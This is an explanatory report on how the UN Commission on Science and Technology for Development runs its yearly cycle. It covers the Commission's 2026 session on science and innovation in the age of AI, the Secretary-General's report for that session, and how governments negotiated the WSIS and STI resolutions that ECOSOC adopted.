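# The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development and AI governance: its annual sessions, themes and resolutions

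## What the Commission is and how its year runs

The Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) is a United Nations body in which 43 governments discuss science, technology and innovation (STI) and their effect on economic and social development, chiefly in poorer countries. It meets for a week each spring in Geneva. It belongs to the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), the UN organ for economic and social policy, and mainly produces draft resolutions for ECOSOC to adopt or reject. The Commission first discussed artificial intelligence as one technology among many, then made it the theme of the 29th session in April 2026.

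ECOSOC created the Commission in 1992, during a reorganisation of the UN's economic and social work, and the members first met in New York in April 1993. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), based in Geneva, has been the secretariat since July 1993, and the Commission has met there since, according to UNCTAD's *Mandate and Institutional Background*. UNCTAD's staff write the background papers, collect outside contributions and organise the meetings.

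### Members and officers

ECOSOC elects the members for four-year terms and divides the seats by region. UNCTAD lists eleven for Africa, nine for Asia and the Pacific, eight for Latin America and the Caribbean, five for Eastern Europe, and ten for "Western European and other States", which includes countries such as Australia and the United States. Terms are staggered, so the membership changes every two years. Five of the ten Western seats, including those of the United States and Canada, come free on 31 December 2026. In April, ECOSOC elected Australia, France, Israel, Türkiye and the United Kingdom to fill them by secret ballot. The United States and Canada did not win seats and could attend the 2027 session only as observers.

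At each session the members elect a bureau of a chair and four vice-chairs to run the next one. In 2026 each of the five regions held one of the five posts. The chair passes from region to region. Muhammadou Kah of the Gambia succeeded Ana Neves of Portugal, Zhang Xian of China succeeded Kah, and Ivars Pundurs of Latvia will preside in 2027. In April 2025 the members postponed the election of a chair from the Asia-Pacific group (CSTD, 2025). Kah stayed on as interim chair for a year, and Zhang took over only on the day the 2026 session opened.

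Between sessions the bureau acts for the whole Commission, sometimes on major decisions. In March 2025, for example, it decided the make-up of the Commission's Working Group on Data Governance, according to UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*. During the session the vice-chairs moderate the panels and lead the negotiations on the draft resolutions. A government outside the bureau probably does best to work through its region's representative there, months before the April session.

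### The World Summit and the 2006 mandate

Much of the Commission's work comes from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). The summit met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005 to agree on how to spread the benefits of information technology and narrow the gap between countries with and without it. The Geneva meeting adopted a plan that divided the work into "action lines", fields such as communications infrastructure, access to knowledge and the media. One or more UN agencies, called facilitators in UN documents, look after each line.

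In resolution 2006/46, ECOSOC (2006) made the Commission the "focal point" for WSIS follow-up across the UN system. The Commission was to review how far governments and agencies had carried out the action lines and other commitments, identify obstacles, and send ECOSOC recommendations. It also kept its original science mandate, so each session now ends with two resolutions, one on WSIS and one on STI. ECOSOC also added ten seats and had the Commission meet in Geneva for five working days a year, at first as a trial.

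In September 2024, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to its Pact for the Future, adding commitments on digital cooperation and AI. In the Compact, the Assembly asked the Commission to set up the data governance working group. The Commission also helps review how governments and agencies carry out the Compact as a whole.

### Who may take part

The summit had given companies, researchers and civil society groups an unusually large role, and ECOSOC wanted to keep some of it. But ECOSOC also decided in 2006 that "the intergovernmental nature of the Commission should be preserved", and it has repeated the phrase in its later decisions on participation. In practice, these groups can attend and speak, but governments make the decisions.

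States without a seat attend as observers, who can speak but not vote. CSTD's *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026) lists South Africa, Saudi Arabia and Kenya among the observers who spoke on the AI theme, and Italy, which is not a member, spoke on WSIS for the European Union. Article 70 of the UN Charter, as reproduced by Lewik, also allows ECOSOC to let UN agencies join its commissions' deliberations "without vote". The agencies have more influence than this formal status suggests, because they run the action lines and supply much of the information the Commission uses in its review.

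Non-governmental organisations can take part in two ways. Most do so through consultative status, ECOSOC's standing accreditation for NGOs. Under the rules in ECOSOC (1996), groups with general or special status may observe public meetings and submit written statements on subjects within their competence, which the UN circulates to the members. Groups on a third list, the Roster, may attend when the subject falls within their field. NGOs without consultative status may take part if they were accredited to the World Summit. ECOSOC has always called this arrangement exceptional but has renewed it each time. ECOSOC's *Decision 2021/255* (2021) extended it to 2025, and in July 2025 ECOSOC extended it again to 2030. An NGO founded since 2005 will normally need consultative status instead. Parallel arrangements cover academic and technical bodies and business.

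Business groups do attend. USCIB, an American business association, sent its digital manager to the 2026 session and published an account of the results. Cost is a more common barrier than accreditation, since the 2026 session was held entirely in person and ECOSOC only urges donors to pay for NGOs from developing countries to attend.

### From one April to the next

The cycle begins at the end of a session and takes more than a year to reach the General Assembly.

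| Step | 2025–26 cycle | 2026–27 cycle | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of theme | 11 April 2025 | 24 April 2026 | The 43 members |
| Intersessional panel | 17 November 2025 | 6 November 2026 | No one; discussion only |
| Secretary-General's report on the theme | February 2026 | Early 2027 (expected) | UN staff |
| Annual session | 20–24 April 2026 | 19–23 April 2027 | The 43 members |
| ECOSOC action | 21 July 2026 | July 2027 (expected) | ECOSOC's 54 members |
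| General Assembly | Autumn 2026 | Autumn 2027 | All UN member states |

**Choosing the theme.** At the closing meeting, members adopt a priority theme for the following year, along with a provisional agenda that ECOSOC must approve in July. Only members decide, so anyone else has to persuade a member beforehand. Stakeholder Forum's *The Stakeholder Empowerment Project* (2026) suggests that civil society groups have their greatest effect on a UN process while governments are still setting its agenda. This is a general observation from an organisation that works with such groups, not a study of the Commission, but it fits the Commission's calendar because the theme determines what the secretariat asks about for the rest of the year. The choice can still change after the meeting. In April 2025, members adopted two themes for 2026, national innovation systems and AI, but only AI reached the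 session as a priority theme.

**Papers and contributions.** Over the summer and autumn, in the most open step of the year, the secretariat writes an issues paper on the theme and invites written answers to its questions. For the 2026–27 theme, data governance, South Centre's *Input to CSTD Inter-Sessional Panel Meeting on Data Governance for Development* (2026) answers the questions one by one, beginning with the difficulties countries face in building and using data capacities. The South Centre is a policy institute of developing countries, and UNCTAD posted its submission online with a disclaimer that the views were the institute's own. The secretariat can consult more widely when it has time. For the twenty-year review of WSIS, CSTD describes online questionnaires, hybrid consultations, written inputs and focus groups that ran from September 2023 to February 2025.

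The intersessional panel brings governments, experts and civil society together in Geneva in October or November, lately for a single day. The 2025 programme opened with a briefing from UNCTAD and a keynote by Ritu Agarwal of Johns Hopkins University, according to Digital Watch's *Inter-sessional Panel of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development*. UNCTAD's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 2026-2027 Inter-sessional Panel* says the panel provides "actionable, evidence-based policy recommendations" to ECOSOC. This slightly overstates its role, since the panel adopts nothing and its findings go to the Commission first. The written record is a summary by the secretariat, and UNCTAD's *Report on the intersessional panel meeting* (2025) notes that the conclusions are the authors' own. The panel gives participants a chance to present evidence to the people who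 are about to write the main report.

**The Secretary-General's report** is published under his name in January or February, and UNCTAD's secretariat presents it in April. Delegates have its recommendations in front of them when they debate the theme. Governments do not negotiate the text, and there is no public round of comments on a draft, so outsiders can influence it only through what they contributed in the autumn. UNCTAD's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 28th session* dates both theme reports for 2025 to 23 January, only three months after the panel. There has also been a yearly report on WSIS, which the Commission's 2026 draft resolution would move to a two-year cycle.

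Anyone with accreditation can easily get into the public part of the week-long session. In 2026, Monday was for a ministerial round table and the AI debate, and Tuesday was for WSIS, data governance and UNCTAD's technical projects. NGOs joined the panels as well as attending. Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change, an Indian NGO, was one of three panellists on WSIS. In a statement to a UN forum in New York that May, the chair reported over 700 registered participants from 95 countries (CSTD, 2026). UNCTAD counted 359 participants the year before, though it may not have been counting registrations.

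Governments negotiate the wording of the draft resolutions in separate informal consultations led by the vice-chairs. In 2026, Brazil and Switzerland guided the WSIS draft, and the Gambia and Estonia guided the STI draft. Companies and NGOs cannot join these negotiations, but they can brief a friendly delegation, ideally with replacement wording ready. Stakeholder Forum reports that civil society groups struggle to turn their suggestions into text amendments. The members adopt the drafts on Friday. They usually aim for agreement, but a member can force a vote, and in 2025 both resolutions passed by 33 votes to 1.

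Kah (2025) told ECOSOC in *Briefing by H.E. Mr. Muhammadou M.O. Kah* that tighter word limits on UN documents had reduced the report of the 28th session to the actions taken and those ECOSOC still had to take. The session's web page is therefore a useful supplement for anyone who wants to follow the arguments.

In July the chair travels to New York and presents the results to ECOSOC, as Xian Zhang did on 21 July 2026 (Zhang, *Briefing by Mr. Xian Zhang*, 2026). ECOSOC's members then act on the Commission's drafts. They can in principle change or refuse them, but they have little time to reopen anything. ECOSOC's *2025 July management segment draft programme* (2025) schedules the Commission's resolutions and decisions together, under a single item, after one general discussion. ECOSOC adopted the 2026 STI text as resolution 2026/14 on the day Zhang spoke, and the heading of ECOSOC's *Science,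 technology and innovation for development* (2026) gives the Commission's recommendation as its origin.

In autumn, the General Assembly negotiates its own resolutions on related subjects. Every UN member state has a vote there, including those without a seat on the Commission or ECOSOC. The Assembly uses the Commission's work as one input but does not go over the Commission's drafts again. *Science, technology and innovation for sustainable development* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, summarised the themes of the Commission's 2024 and 2025 sessions for delegates, and the Assembly adopted a resolution with the same title that December.

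The Commission's 2026 draft provides for a review of the WSIS resolution only every second year from 2028, unless governments agree otherwise, while the assessment of progress stays annual. In the draft, the Commission also asks the agencies that run the action lines to brief it before each session.

### What a resolution can do

The Commission's drafts do not become law even if ECOSOC adopts them, because ECOSOC "can only make recommendations" and cannot enforce its decisions (World Federation of United Nations Associations [WFUNA], 2023).

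The texts use mild verbs for anyone outside the UN. In the STI resolution, governments "are encouraged to take into account the findings of the Commission" and to "consider" a list of actions, so a government that takes none of these actions has broken no obligation. The 2026 WSIS text "calls upon all business enterprises" to respect human rights, and names surveillance firms and social media platforms in particular, but it creates no penalty and no body to hear complaints.

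"Requests" is a stronger word, and ECOSOC mostly uses it for the UN's own officials and agencies. When it requests a report from the Secretary-General or from the agencies behind the action lines, they are expected to produce one, usually by a stated session and often with no new money. "Decides" is stronger still, but in these two resolutions it applies only to the Commission's own timetable. The resolutions also have a lasting effect on later texts. The 2026 STI resolution recommends that governments keep working on it between sessions "on the basis of the present resolution", so wording agreed one April becomes the starting point for the next.

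## Choosing a theme and debating it: from rapid technological change to AI

The Commission came to AI through a wider subject that UN documents call "rapid technological change". In resolution 72/242, adopted in December 2017, the General Assembly asked the Commission to consider how fast-moving technologies would affect the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN members set for 2030. UNCTAD's staff responded with a paper published in 2019. In resolution 73/17, adopted in 2018, the Assembly asked the Commission to coordinate its work with the Technology Facilitation Mechanism, a UN arrangement for applying science to the SDGs. This request covered AI among other technologies, according to Digital Watch's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development*.

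The Assembly has since returned to rapid technological change in resolutions 77/320 and 79/334. The STI draft resolution in the CSTD's 2026 report encourages the Commission to contribute to another debate on the subject during the Assembly session that opened in September 2026. A delegation that wants to raise a technology other than AI can still cite this series of resolutions.

### Themes from 2019 to 2027

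In most years the Commission has two priority themes. The last column below is based on their titles and Digital Watch's descriptions, so "absent" means only that AI was not part of the announced subject, though delegates may well have mentioned it.

| Session | Priority themes | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 22nd, 2019 | Impact of rapid technological change; resilient communities and citizen science | One technology among several |
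| 23rd, 2020 | Harnessing rapid technological change; space technologies | One technology among several |
| 24th, 2021 | Blockchain; health | Absent |
| 25th, 2022 | Industry 4.0; sustainable cities after the pandemic | One technology among several |
| 26th, 2023 | Cleaner and more productive industry; water and sanitation | One technology among several |
| 27th, 2024 | Data for development; global cooperation in STI | Absent |
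| 28th, 2025 | Diversifying economies through digitalization; technology foresight and assessment | One technology among several |
| 29th, 2026 | STI in the age of AI | Named subject |
| 30th, 2027 | Data governance for development | Absent from the title, though closely related |

No theme from 2019 to 2025 named AI, although the members chose a single technology, blockchain, as a theme for 2021. AI fell under broader themes such as Industry 4.0, which also covers big data, connected devices and robots in industry. Digital Watch reports that delegates regularly discussed AI at the intersessional panels, where they raised misuse, ethical guidelines and the weak representation of developing countries in AI governance.

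### Broad themes and named ones

At the 2025 session, one theme was the broad subject of diversifying economies, and delegates debating it mentioned AI mostly in national examples. UNCTAD's *Summary of the discussions* (2025) records that Guatemala was using AI to monitor malnutrition in real time, and that the Philippines had put $23 million into AI research between 2018 and 2024. The obstacles delegates described, which were poor connectivity, lack of finance and a shortage of skills, would apply to almost any digital technology. The other theme was methods governments can use to anticipate the effects of new technologies in general.

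The most pointed treatment of AI that week came from outside both themes. UNCTAD's Secretary-General presented the organisation's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, subtitled *Inclusive Artificial Intelligence for Development*. UNCTAD identifies infrastructure, data and skills as the three things that developing countries most need in order to benefit from AI. The Secretary-General repeated its call for five actions:

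- investing in readiness for AI
- giving all countries a voice in global governance
- overcoming AI monopolies
- holding the technology industry accountable
- strengthening international cooperation

The report also projects that the AI market will grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. Speakers at the Commission have repeated the second figure ever since, but it measures the size of the market and gives little indication of how much that market would benefit poorer countries.

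Under a broad theme, a country with no AI industry can speak from its own experience, and foresight methods remain useful when the technology changes, but the advice is general. With AI as the named subject, the secretariat could take up problems that hardly arise with other technologies, such as who counts as the inventor when an AI system has contributed to an invention.

Naming AI still left open what the Commission would discuss about it, and governments had wanted different things. According to UNCTAD, the Holy See proposed at the October 2024 intersessional panel that the Commission advance talks on AI governance and help draw up guidelines for ethical development. Russia warned of AI misuse and asked for technology transfer. In April 2025, several delegates wanted the Commission to become the intergovernmental forum for key decisions on digital policy, including AI. Others favoured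 voluntary, innovation-friendly models and opposed overly centralised approaches.

The members avoided that dispute with the title they adopted on 11 April 2025, "Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence". The subject was still science and innovation policy, with AI as the new condition under which governments had to make that policy. Anyone lobbying over a future theme should probably pay as much attention to the policy area named in the title as to the technology.

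### From the choice of theme to the report

The secretariat then had ten months to produce its report. The intersessional panel met on 17 November 2025. eTrade for all's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 2025-2026 Inter-sessional Panel* (2025) still listed national innovation systems, the other theme adopted in April. UNCTAD's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 2025-2026 Inter-sessional Panel* (2025), the organiser's page, lists AI as the only theme, plus an update from the Working Group on Data Governance.

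According to CSTD's *Programme* (2025), Zhang Xian, the incoming chair, led the morning discussion on AI. Wai Kit Si Tou, an UNCTAD economist, introduced the theme before Ritu Agarwal's presentation. The approach was economic from the start. Moreno's opening speech, *UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development* (2025), began with innovation as a source of growth and human progress.

Seventeen governments and nine UN entities sent in contributions on the theme. The governments included Brazil, China, Japan, Russia and Switzerland, but not the United States. The report's acknowledgements list no company or NGO.

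Contributing seems to have helped governments get their work into the report. At least twelve of the seventeen that contributed appear in its examples of national programmes, though the secretariat also found examples from countries that had sent nothing, such as Kenya and Malaysia. ITU (2025), an eight-page contribution from the International Telecommunication Union, described more than 470 AI standards, published or in development, and a programme to train 10,000 people in AI skills during 2025. The report's chapter on building capacity included the training programme, but the report did not mention the number of standards. This suggests that contributors are more likely to influence the text with short, concrete cases that fit the secretariat's questions.

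### The argument of the Secretary-General's report

The resulting United Nations document, *Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence*, is dated 9 February 2026. It is fifteen pages long and is written for policymakers in developing countries.

The secretariat divides research and development (R&D) into four stages, in which researchers form an idea, build up basic knowledge, turn it into a prototype and bring a product to market. AI can speed up all four. It can extract relevant findings from the scientific literature, draw conclusions from large datasets, propose hypotheses that researchers might not have thought of, and simulate experiments that would be slow, expensive or risky to run. It can also shorten the time between stages, because test results can feed back into the design as they arrive.

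The secretariat cites drug discovery, new materials and weather forecasting as evidence, along with surveys in which researchers reported saving time and money. Much of this dates from 2022 to 2024, which is old for this field, so the report probably understates what AI can now do in research.

Policymakers once assumed, the secretariat argues, that paying for basic research would lead to new products and growth. In many developing countries growth did not follow, and governments came to see innovation as a process of trial and adjustment. AI makes the adjustment more urgent because a rule can be out of date before it takes full effect. The secretariat derives three areas of policy from this.

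**Agile and adaptive policy** means rules that governments can test and revise. The main example is the regulatory sandbox, which lets a company try out a product under supervision without having to meet every regulation. The regulator collects data during the trial and uses it to improve the rules. Brazil's data protection authority runs a sandbox for AI, and Kenya has one for information and communications technology.

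**Collaboration and inclusivity** covers joint research, AI centres and training. In Türkiye, a company applying for one type of AI grant must partner with at least one other company and one research laboratory or public research centre.

**Responsible AI and data governance** covers ethics, accountability and the handling of data. The Republic of Korea's "data dam" initiative, for instance, collects large data sets for AI and applies quality guidelines and privacy rules. Cambodia consulted the public while preparing its national AI strategy.

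These examples show how the schemes work but rarely what they achieved. They do not show whether Brazil changed a rule because of its sandbox, or whether the Turkish partnerships produced anything useful. The report is a good catalogue of options for a ministry, but much weaker as evidence for choosing between them.

### Fourteen recommendations

At the national level, the secretariat encourages developing countries to:

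1. write strategies that make AI part of wider science policy
2. use flexible tools such as sandboxes
3. adapt intellectual property law, including the rules on inventors and on training data
4. use AI in policymaking itself
5. fund research across disciplines and set up AI research centres
6. train specialists and educate the public
7. adopt ethical frameworks and develop ways to measure AI risks
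8. build large, diverse data sets while enforcing privacy rules

The six international recommendations deal with what other countries and organisations could do to help:

1. connect open science platforms and give researchers from developing countries access to them
2. help governments build open science into their national strategies
3. promote open licences and data-sharing in trade and intellectual property policy
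4. support scientific and technical training
5. teach policymakers about AI and help them to identify priority sectors
6. bring ethical guidelines for AI in research closer together

The first, second and fifth of these mention the Commission as a channel for cooperation, policy reviews or training, so they are the easiest for a delegation to follow up in Geneva.

None of the fourteen items has a budget or deadline, and they are not ranked by priority. The secretariat advises governments to weigh trade-offs and limited capacity, but a small ministry gets little help in deciding which of the eight national items to postpone.

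The secretariat also gives less weight to some of the sharper points in the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*. It notes that patents and control over commercial models are concentrated in a few countries and firms, and proposes more openness and sharing in response. In its recommendations, it does not mention competition policy or set out duties for the companies that build the leading models.

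### Risks in the report, and those it leaves out

The secretariat names four ethical concerns. People can use AI to spread false scientific information that is hard to detect. Non-experts may find it easier to misuse advanced technologies, "such as in the creation of biological hazards". Research data may expose personal or confidential information. And scientists may lose skills, or never acquire them, if they leave too much work to machines.

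The secretariat discusses the last of these most fully, particularly the danger that young researchers will be unable to spot an AI system's mistakes. It gives biological misuse one sentence and leaves it out of the conclusion, which repeats the concerns about scientific fraud, privacy and deskilling. The recommendation that comes closest to addressing biological misuse is a general call for safeguards against "bias or misuse".

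This omission matters because much of the advice favours openness. The secretariat explains that open models can save developing countries money and let their universities experiment, and it acknowledges that security concerns have held back open approaches. But it does not ask whether an open model could aid the biological misuse it has just described, or how a government should decide which models are safe to share.

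The report does not discuss loss of control, meaning AI systems that act in ways their developers or users cannot correct or stop. It also does not discuss how developers or governments should test frontier models, the most capable ones, before release. It mentions the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris only in a footnote listing initiatives with shared principles. India's AI safety institute appears in the main text, as an example of a country adapting research on AI risks to local needs.

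This is partly because the report is about innovation policy in developing countries, few of which train frontier models. But people in those countries will use many of the same models as everyone else, and their governments have the same interest in knowing who tested those models and what the tests found.

### The debate of 20 April 2026

The Commission took up the theme on the first afternoon of the session. CSTD's concept note for the debate, *Science, Technology and Innovation in the Age of AI* (2026), gave each panellist 15 minutes and each speaker from the floor five. It listed five questions, on AI's effects on research, the position of developing countries, successful policies, open science and international cooperation. The panel's stated aim included protection against AI's risks, but none of the questions was directly about them.

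The speeches that morning had been about who would benefit from AI. UNCTAD's opening statement, *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 29th session*, warned that a "handful of economies and a handful of firms" held the capacity to build and shape AI. Countries still fighting hunger and malaria could not afford the necessary investments.

None of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters is in a developing country, ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, said in *29th session of the Commission on Science and Technology for Sustainable Development* (2026). Only 24 countries have computing facilities suitable for training AI models, and 33 have facilities suitable for running them. She called for action on infrastructure, investment and capacity together, since infrastructure sits idle if nobody has the skills to use it.

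Three panellists spoke in the afternoon: Amir Lebdioui, who directs a centre on technology and industrialisation at Oxford; Alice Abreu, an emerita professor in Rio de Janeiro and a member of the Commission's Gender Advisory Board; and Kenny Shui of the Our Hong Kong Foundation. Nobody on the panel represented an AI developer or a safety institute. The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue also gave a briefing.

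Twelve countries then spoke from the floor, including China, the United Kingdom, Indonesia, Cuba and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The CSTD report does not list the United States among the speakers, although it was a member of the Commission. A year earlier, the US delegation had told the ministerial meeting about the American AI Action Plan.

In the CSTD statement to a UN forum in May, Zhang, as chair, reported that speakers in the discussion had called AI "not a neutral technology" and said policy choices would shape its course. They wanted more investment in infrastructure, skills and local innovation, and worried about the concentration of technological power. In July, Zhang told ECOSOC of a fear that AI would deepen divides in science between and within countries. The Commission had therefore emphasised that AI governance must go together with capacity-building and fair access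 to digital infrastructure. For developing countries, this is also a bargaining position, because it ties any discussion of rules to a discussion of resources.

Neither account attributes a view to a particular government or describes a disagreement. The chair of a UN meeting has good reason to stress common ground, so the lack of reported disagreement is weak evidence that everyone agreed. The Commission's official report lists the speakers but not their arguments. Governments stated some of their differences openly on the Friday, when they had to accept or reject wording.

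One disagreement about AI itself surfaced in that week's side events. The organisers of a Wednesday morning meeting, announced in UNCTAD's *CSTD side event* (2026), argued that people still widely underestimate AI's impact because they think of it as a set of digital tools. The secretariat's report treats AI in much that way, as a tool for faster research. At a Monday side event, Chinese government bodies presented AI for regional sustainable development, with a robot demonstration on the programme, according to eTrade for all's *CSTD side event* (2026). Side events have no formal effect on the results, but people can use them to raise matters that the theme leaves out.

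Ambitions for the Commission's role had also become more modest. In 2025, several delegates had wanted governments to make key decisions on AI there. A year later, the chair told the May forum that participants recognised the Commission as a platform for "dialogue, coordination and knowledge exchange". By then the General Assembly had created the Global Dialogue as a separate forum for governments to discuss AI governance.

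## Negotiating the resolutions and what they say about AI

Governments reach formal agreement at a session only in the two resolutions they send to ECOSOC at the end of the week, not in the speeches or panels. They use the WSIS resolution to review progress on the World Summit's commitments and give UN agencies further work. The STI resolution is a long list of suggestions for governments, the Commission and UNCTAD.

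The negotiation normally takes two days, according to Konstantinos Komaitis's analysis for the Atlantic Council, *How the US retreat from the UN endangers the future of internet governance*. In 2026, each pair of vice-chairs leading the talks had one member from a developing country and one from a European country, which probably made it easier to talk to both sides.

### How governments object

A government that fails to change a passage in the negotiations still has several options on the Friday. It can dissociate itself from a paragraph, formally stating that it does not accept it while letting the whole text pass. Guatemala, Paraguay and Ecuador did this in April 2026 over paragraph 9 of the WSIS text, which covers the gap between men and women in access to digital technology and includes a call to combat gender-based violence carried out through technology. The paragraph stayed in the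 text, but the three governments can now show that they never agreed to it. The CSTD report does not include their reasons.

Paraguay also recorded its position on paragraphs 55 and 74 "relating to the 2030 Agenda", the UN plan that contains the SDGs. In the final text, paragraph 55 is about the UN's new AI bodies, and the mention of the 2030 Agenda is in paragraph 54. The reference to paragraph 55 is probably a slip or comes from an earlier draft, so it is not good evidence that Paraguay opposed the AI bodies.

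Brazil reserved its position on three passages of the STI text, which leaves it free to argue the point again. It objected to the qualifiers "voluntary" and "mutually agreed" on the transfer of technology. Of the two, only "mutually agreed" appears in the final version of those passages. It leaves the owner of a technology free to refuse a transfer or set the price. In the WSIS text, which Brazil helped to negotiate, ECOSOC calls for "transfer of technology and knowledge to developing countries" without any such condition. Both versions are now agreed UN language, so a delegation can quote whichever supports its position.

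The most drastic option is to call a vote, as the United States did on both texts in April 2025. It lost each vote by 33 to 1, with the other nine members voting neither for nor against, according to CSTD's *Report on the twenty-eighth session* (2025). Komaitis writes that this was the first US call for a vote in twenty years of WSIS reviews at the Commission. That day the members also voted 25 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to extend the mandate of the Gender Advisory Board.

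The US delegation objected to references to the SDGs, climate change and gender. It said it would no longer affirm the SDGs "as a matter of course" and called such programmes inconsistent with state sovereignty. It wanted the WSIS process to focus on the prosperity that digital technology can bring, and would not endorse diversity policies it considered demeaning. None of the objections Komaitis quotes concerned AI.

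Komaitis feared that the United States was isolating itself and leaving China and Russia to shape the rules. Consensus has survived better than he expected, at least formally. In April 2026 the US delegation made a general statement and let both texts pass without a vote. The CSTD report does not give the content of the statement. By then the WSIS text no longer mentioned climate change, though it still referred often to the SDGs. The members were cutting the text heavily that year, so the removal of climate change may have had little to do with American pressure.

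### The twenty-year review

In 2024, ECOSOC asked the Commission to collect views on the first twenty years of WSIS and debate them in April 2025. The General Assembly was to hold its own review, known as WSIS+20, that December. Kah told ECOSOC that the Commission had spent a full day on the subject and based its discussion on a study by UNCTAD's secretariat.

The main difficulty was overlap. Since September 2024 the UN had had two broad sets of digital commitments, those of the World Summit and those of the Global Digital Compact. The Commission proposed to fit the newer agreement into the older machinery. It recommended that:

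- the agencies behind each action line take on the matching commitments in the Compact
- the UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS), through which UN agencies coordinate their digital work, bring in more UN offices and take advice from outside government
- UNGIS write a joint road map for both agreements and present it in April 2026
- the review strengthen the Commission itself

On 29 July 2025, ECOSOC adopted the WSIS text as resolution 2025/18, *Assessment of the progress made*, and the STI text as resolution 2025/19.

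It is less certain whether ECOSOC voted as the Commission had. In *CSTD WSIS Resolution adopted by Ecosoc*, a post to a mailing list of the Internet Governance Forum (a UN forum open to companies and civil society), parminder (2025) wrote that ECOSOC had adopted the WSIS text by consensus. The post is weak evidence because the writer's reason was that the text could not pass any other way, and ECOSOC can decide by majority.

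The same writer complained that Western governments had used the text to keep political questions out of the December review, and that developing countries lacked the resources to respond. The writer also argued that calls to "avoid duplication" had replaced decisions about the power of large technology companies. The criticism has some force, because all four recommendations above are about how the UN organises itself rather than what companies or governments should do.

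The General Assembly completed the review on 17 December 2025 by adopting resolution 80/173. It did so by consensus, according to *WSIS+20 Outcomes* by WACC, an NGO that works on communication rights. *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, by the civil society project CADE, reports that the Assembly made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. The next full review will be in 2035. The United States, Saudi Arabia, India and Israel gave explanations alongside or after the adoption, and Saudi Arabia expressed reservations about various paragraphs, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*.

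Governments pledged stronger safeguards on AI, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Member States Pledge to Narrow Digital Divides, Strengthen AI Safeguards*. ECOSOC drew on resolution 80/173 for both of its 2026 texts. It cited the resolution in the paragraph that encourages help for developing countries with AI, and again as one of three sources of principles for "ethical, safe and inclusive" AI.

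IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20* lists the Commission's review among the documents the Assembly built on, and the Assembly took up most of the Commission's recommendations. It asked the agencies for road maps that link the action lines to the Compact. It also backed a joint road map for UNGIS and invited the group to take in more members. The Commission itself gained less. It will receive more reports, but in 2026 ECOSOC only reaffirmed the role it had given the Commission twenty years earlier.

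UNGIS presented the first version of the joint road map in April 2026. Participants welcomed it and asked for more detail. In the resolution, ECOSOC only "takes note" of this version and calls for annual updates with "detailed timelines, clear responsibilities and measurable targets". Readers would expect these in any road map, so the first version was probably short of them.

### AI in the WSIS texts of 2025 and 2026

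The Commission's 2026 text became ECOSOC resolution 2026/13, *Assessment of the progress made* (2026). It has 77 numbered paragraphs, down from 138 the year before, but the number that mention AI fell only from eight to seven. The table lists these seven roughly from the weakest verb to the strongest.

| Verb | Year and paragraph | Matter | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes note | 2025, 44 | A report on AI and internet connectivity | No one |
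| Takes note | 2025, 52 | The final report of a UN advisory body on AI | No one |
| Notes | 2025, 51 | AI's growing effect on society, and concerns about harm | No one |
| Notes | 2025, 53 | ITU's AI for Good platform | No one |
| Notes | 2026, 41 | The need for more capacity-building, including in AI | No one named |
| Notes with great concern | 2026, 6 | Countries that lack the capacity to develop and use AI | No one |
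| Recognizes | 2025, 39 | The importance of building people's capacity in AI | No one named |
| Recognizes | 2025, 47 | The AI divide between and within countries | No one named |
| Recognizes | 2025, 100 | Wider participation in "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | The Commission, which should consider the effects of rapid technological change |
| Recognizes | 2026, 22 | UNESCO's work on AI | No one |
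| Acknowledges | 2026, 31 | Open AI models as digital public goods that need investment | "All stakeholders" |
| Welcomes | 2025, 50 | UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and a General Assembly resolution on AI | No one |
| Welcomes | 2026, 55 | The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | No one |
| Encourages | 2026, 24 | International partnerships on AI capacity-building | No one named |
| Calls for | 2026, 5 | Better access to digital technology, given divides that extend to AI | No one named |

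None of these paragraphs sets a deadline or gives a particular government or agency a new task on AI. The closest to a new task is the 2025 reminder that the Commission should consider rapid technological change, which it was already doing.

Paragraph 24 is the most practical part of the 2026 text. In it, ECOSOC encourages partnerships that would develop education and training programmes, widen access to open AI models, training data and computing power, and help with training and developing models. It also wants existing UN bodies to support skills in high-performance computing in developing countries. This is an advance on the 2025 text, in which ECOSOC recognised that capacity in AI mattered but did not describe how to build it. But ECOSOC does not say who should form the partnerships, how much computing power they should provide or who should pay. A ministry can cite the paragraph to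 show a donor that UN members agreed on the purpose, but the donor can still refuse to fund the work.

In paragraph 55, ECOSOC welcomes the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, as platforms for assessing evidence and for cooperation on AI governance. A year earlier, it could only take note of an advisory body's report on the subject. ECOSOC expresses political support for the two bodies in this paragraph, but it does not ask the Commission to contribute to them or ask them to report to the Commission, so any working relationship would have to be built separately.

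In 2026, ECOSOC also dropped a paragraph from the WSIS text that had acknowledged concerns about AI's effects on employment, labour, the environment, human rights and the integrity of information. Unequal access is now the only problem that the text explicitly connects with AI. ECOSOC did not mention the testing of advanced models, their deliberate misuse or loss of control over them in either 2025 or 2026.

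Paragraph 25 of the 2026 text bears on AI, though it does not mention it. In it, ECOSOC recognises that countries will not share fairly in the digital economy while technology and market power stay concentrated in a few hands. This goes further than the recommendations in the Secretary-General's AI report, which left out competition policy. ECOSOC again does not say who should act.

### Work due in April 2027

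ECOSOC did set deadlines for tasks elsewhere in the 2026 text. None of these tasks is specifically about AI, but several could cover it in the ways suggested in the last column below.

| Who reports | What they owe the Commission | Where AI could come in |
|---|---|---|
| The agencies behind the action lines | Road maps with measurable targets, linked to the SDGs and the Compact | The Compact includes commitments on AI |
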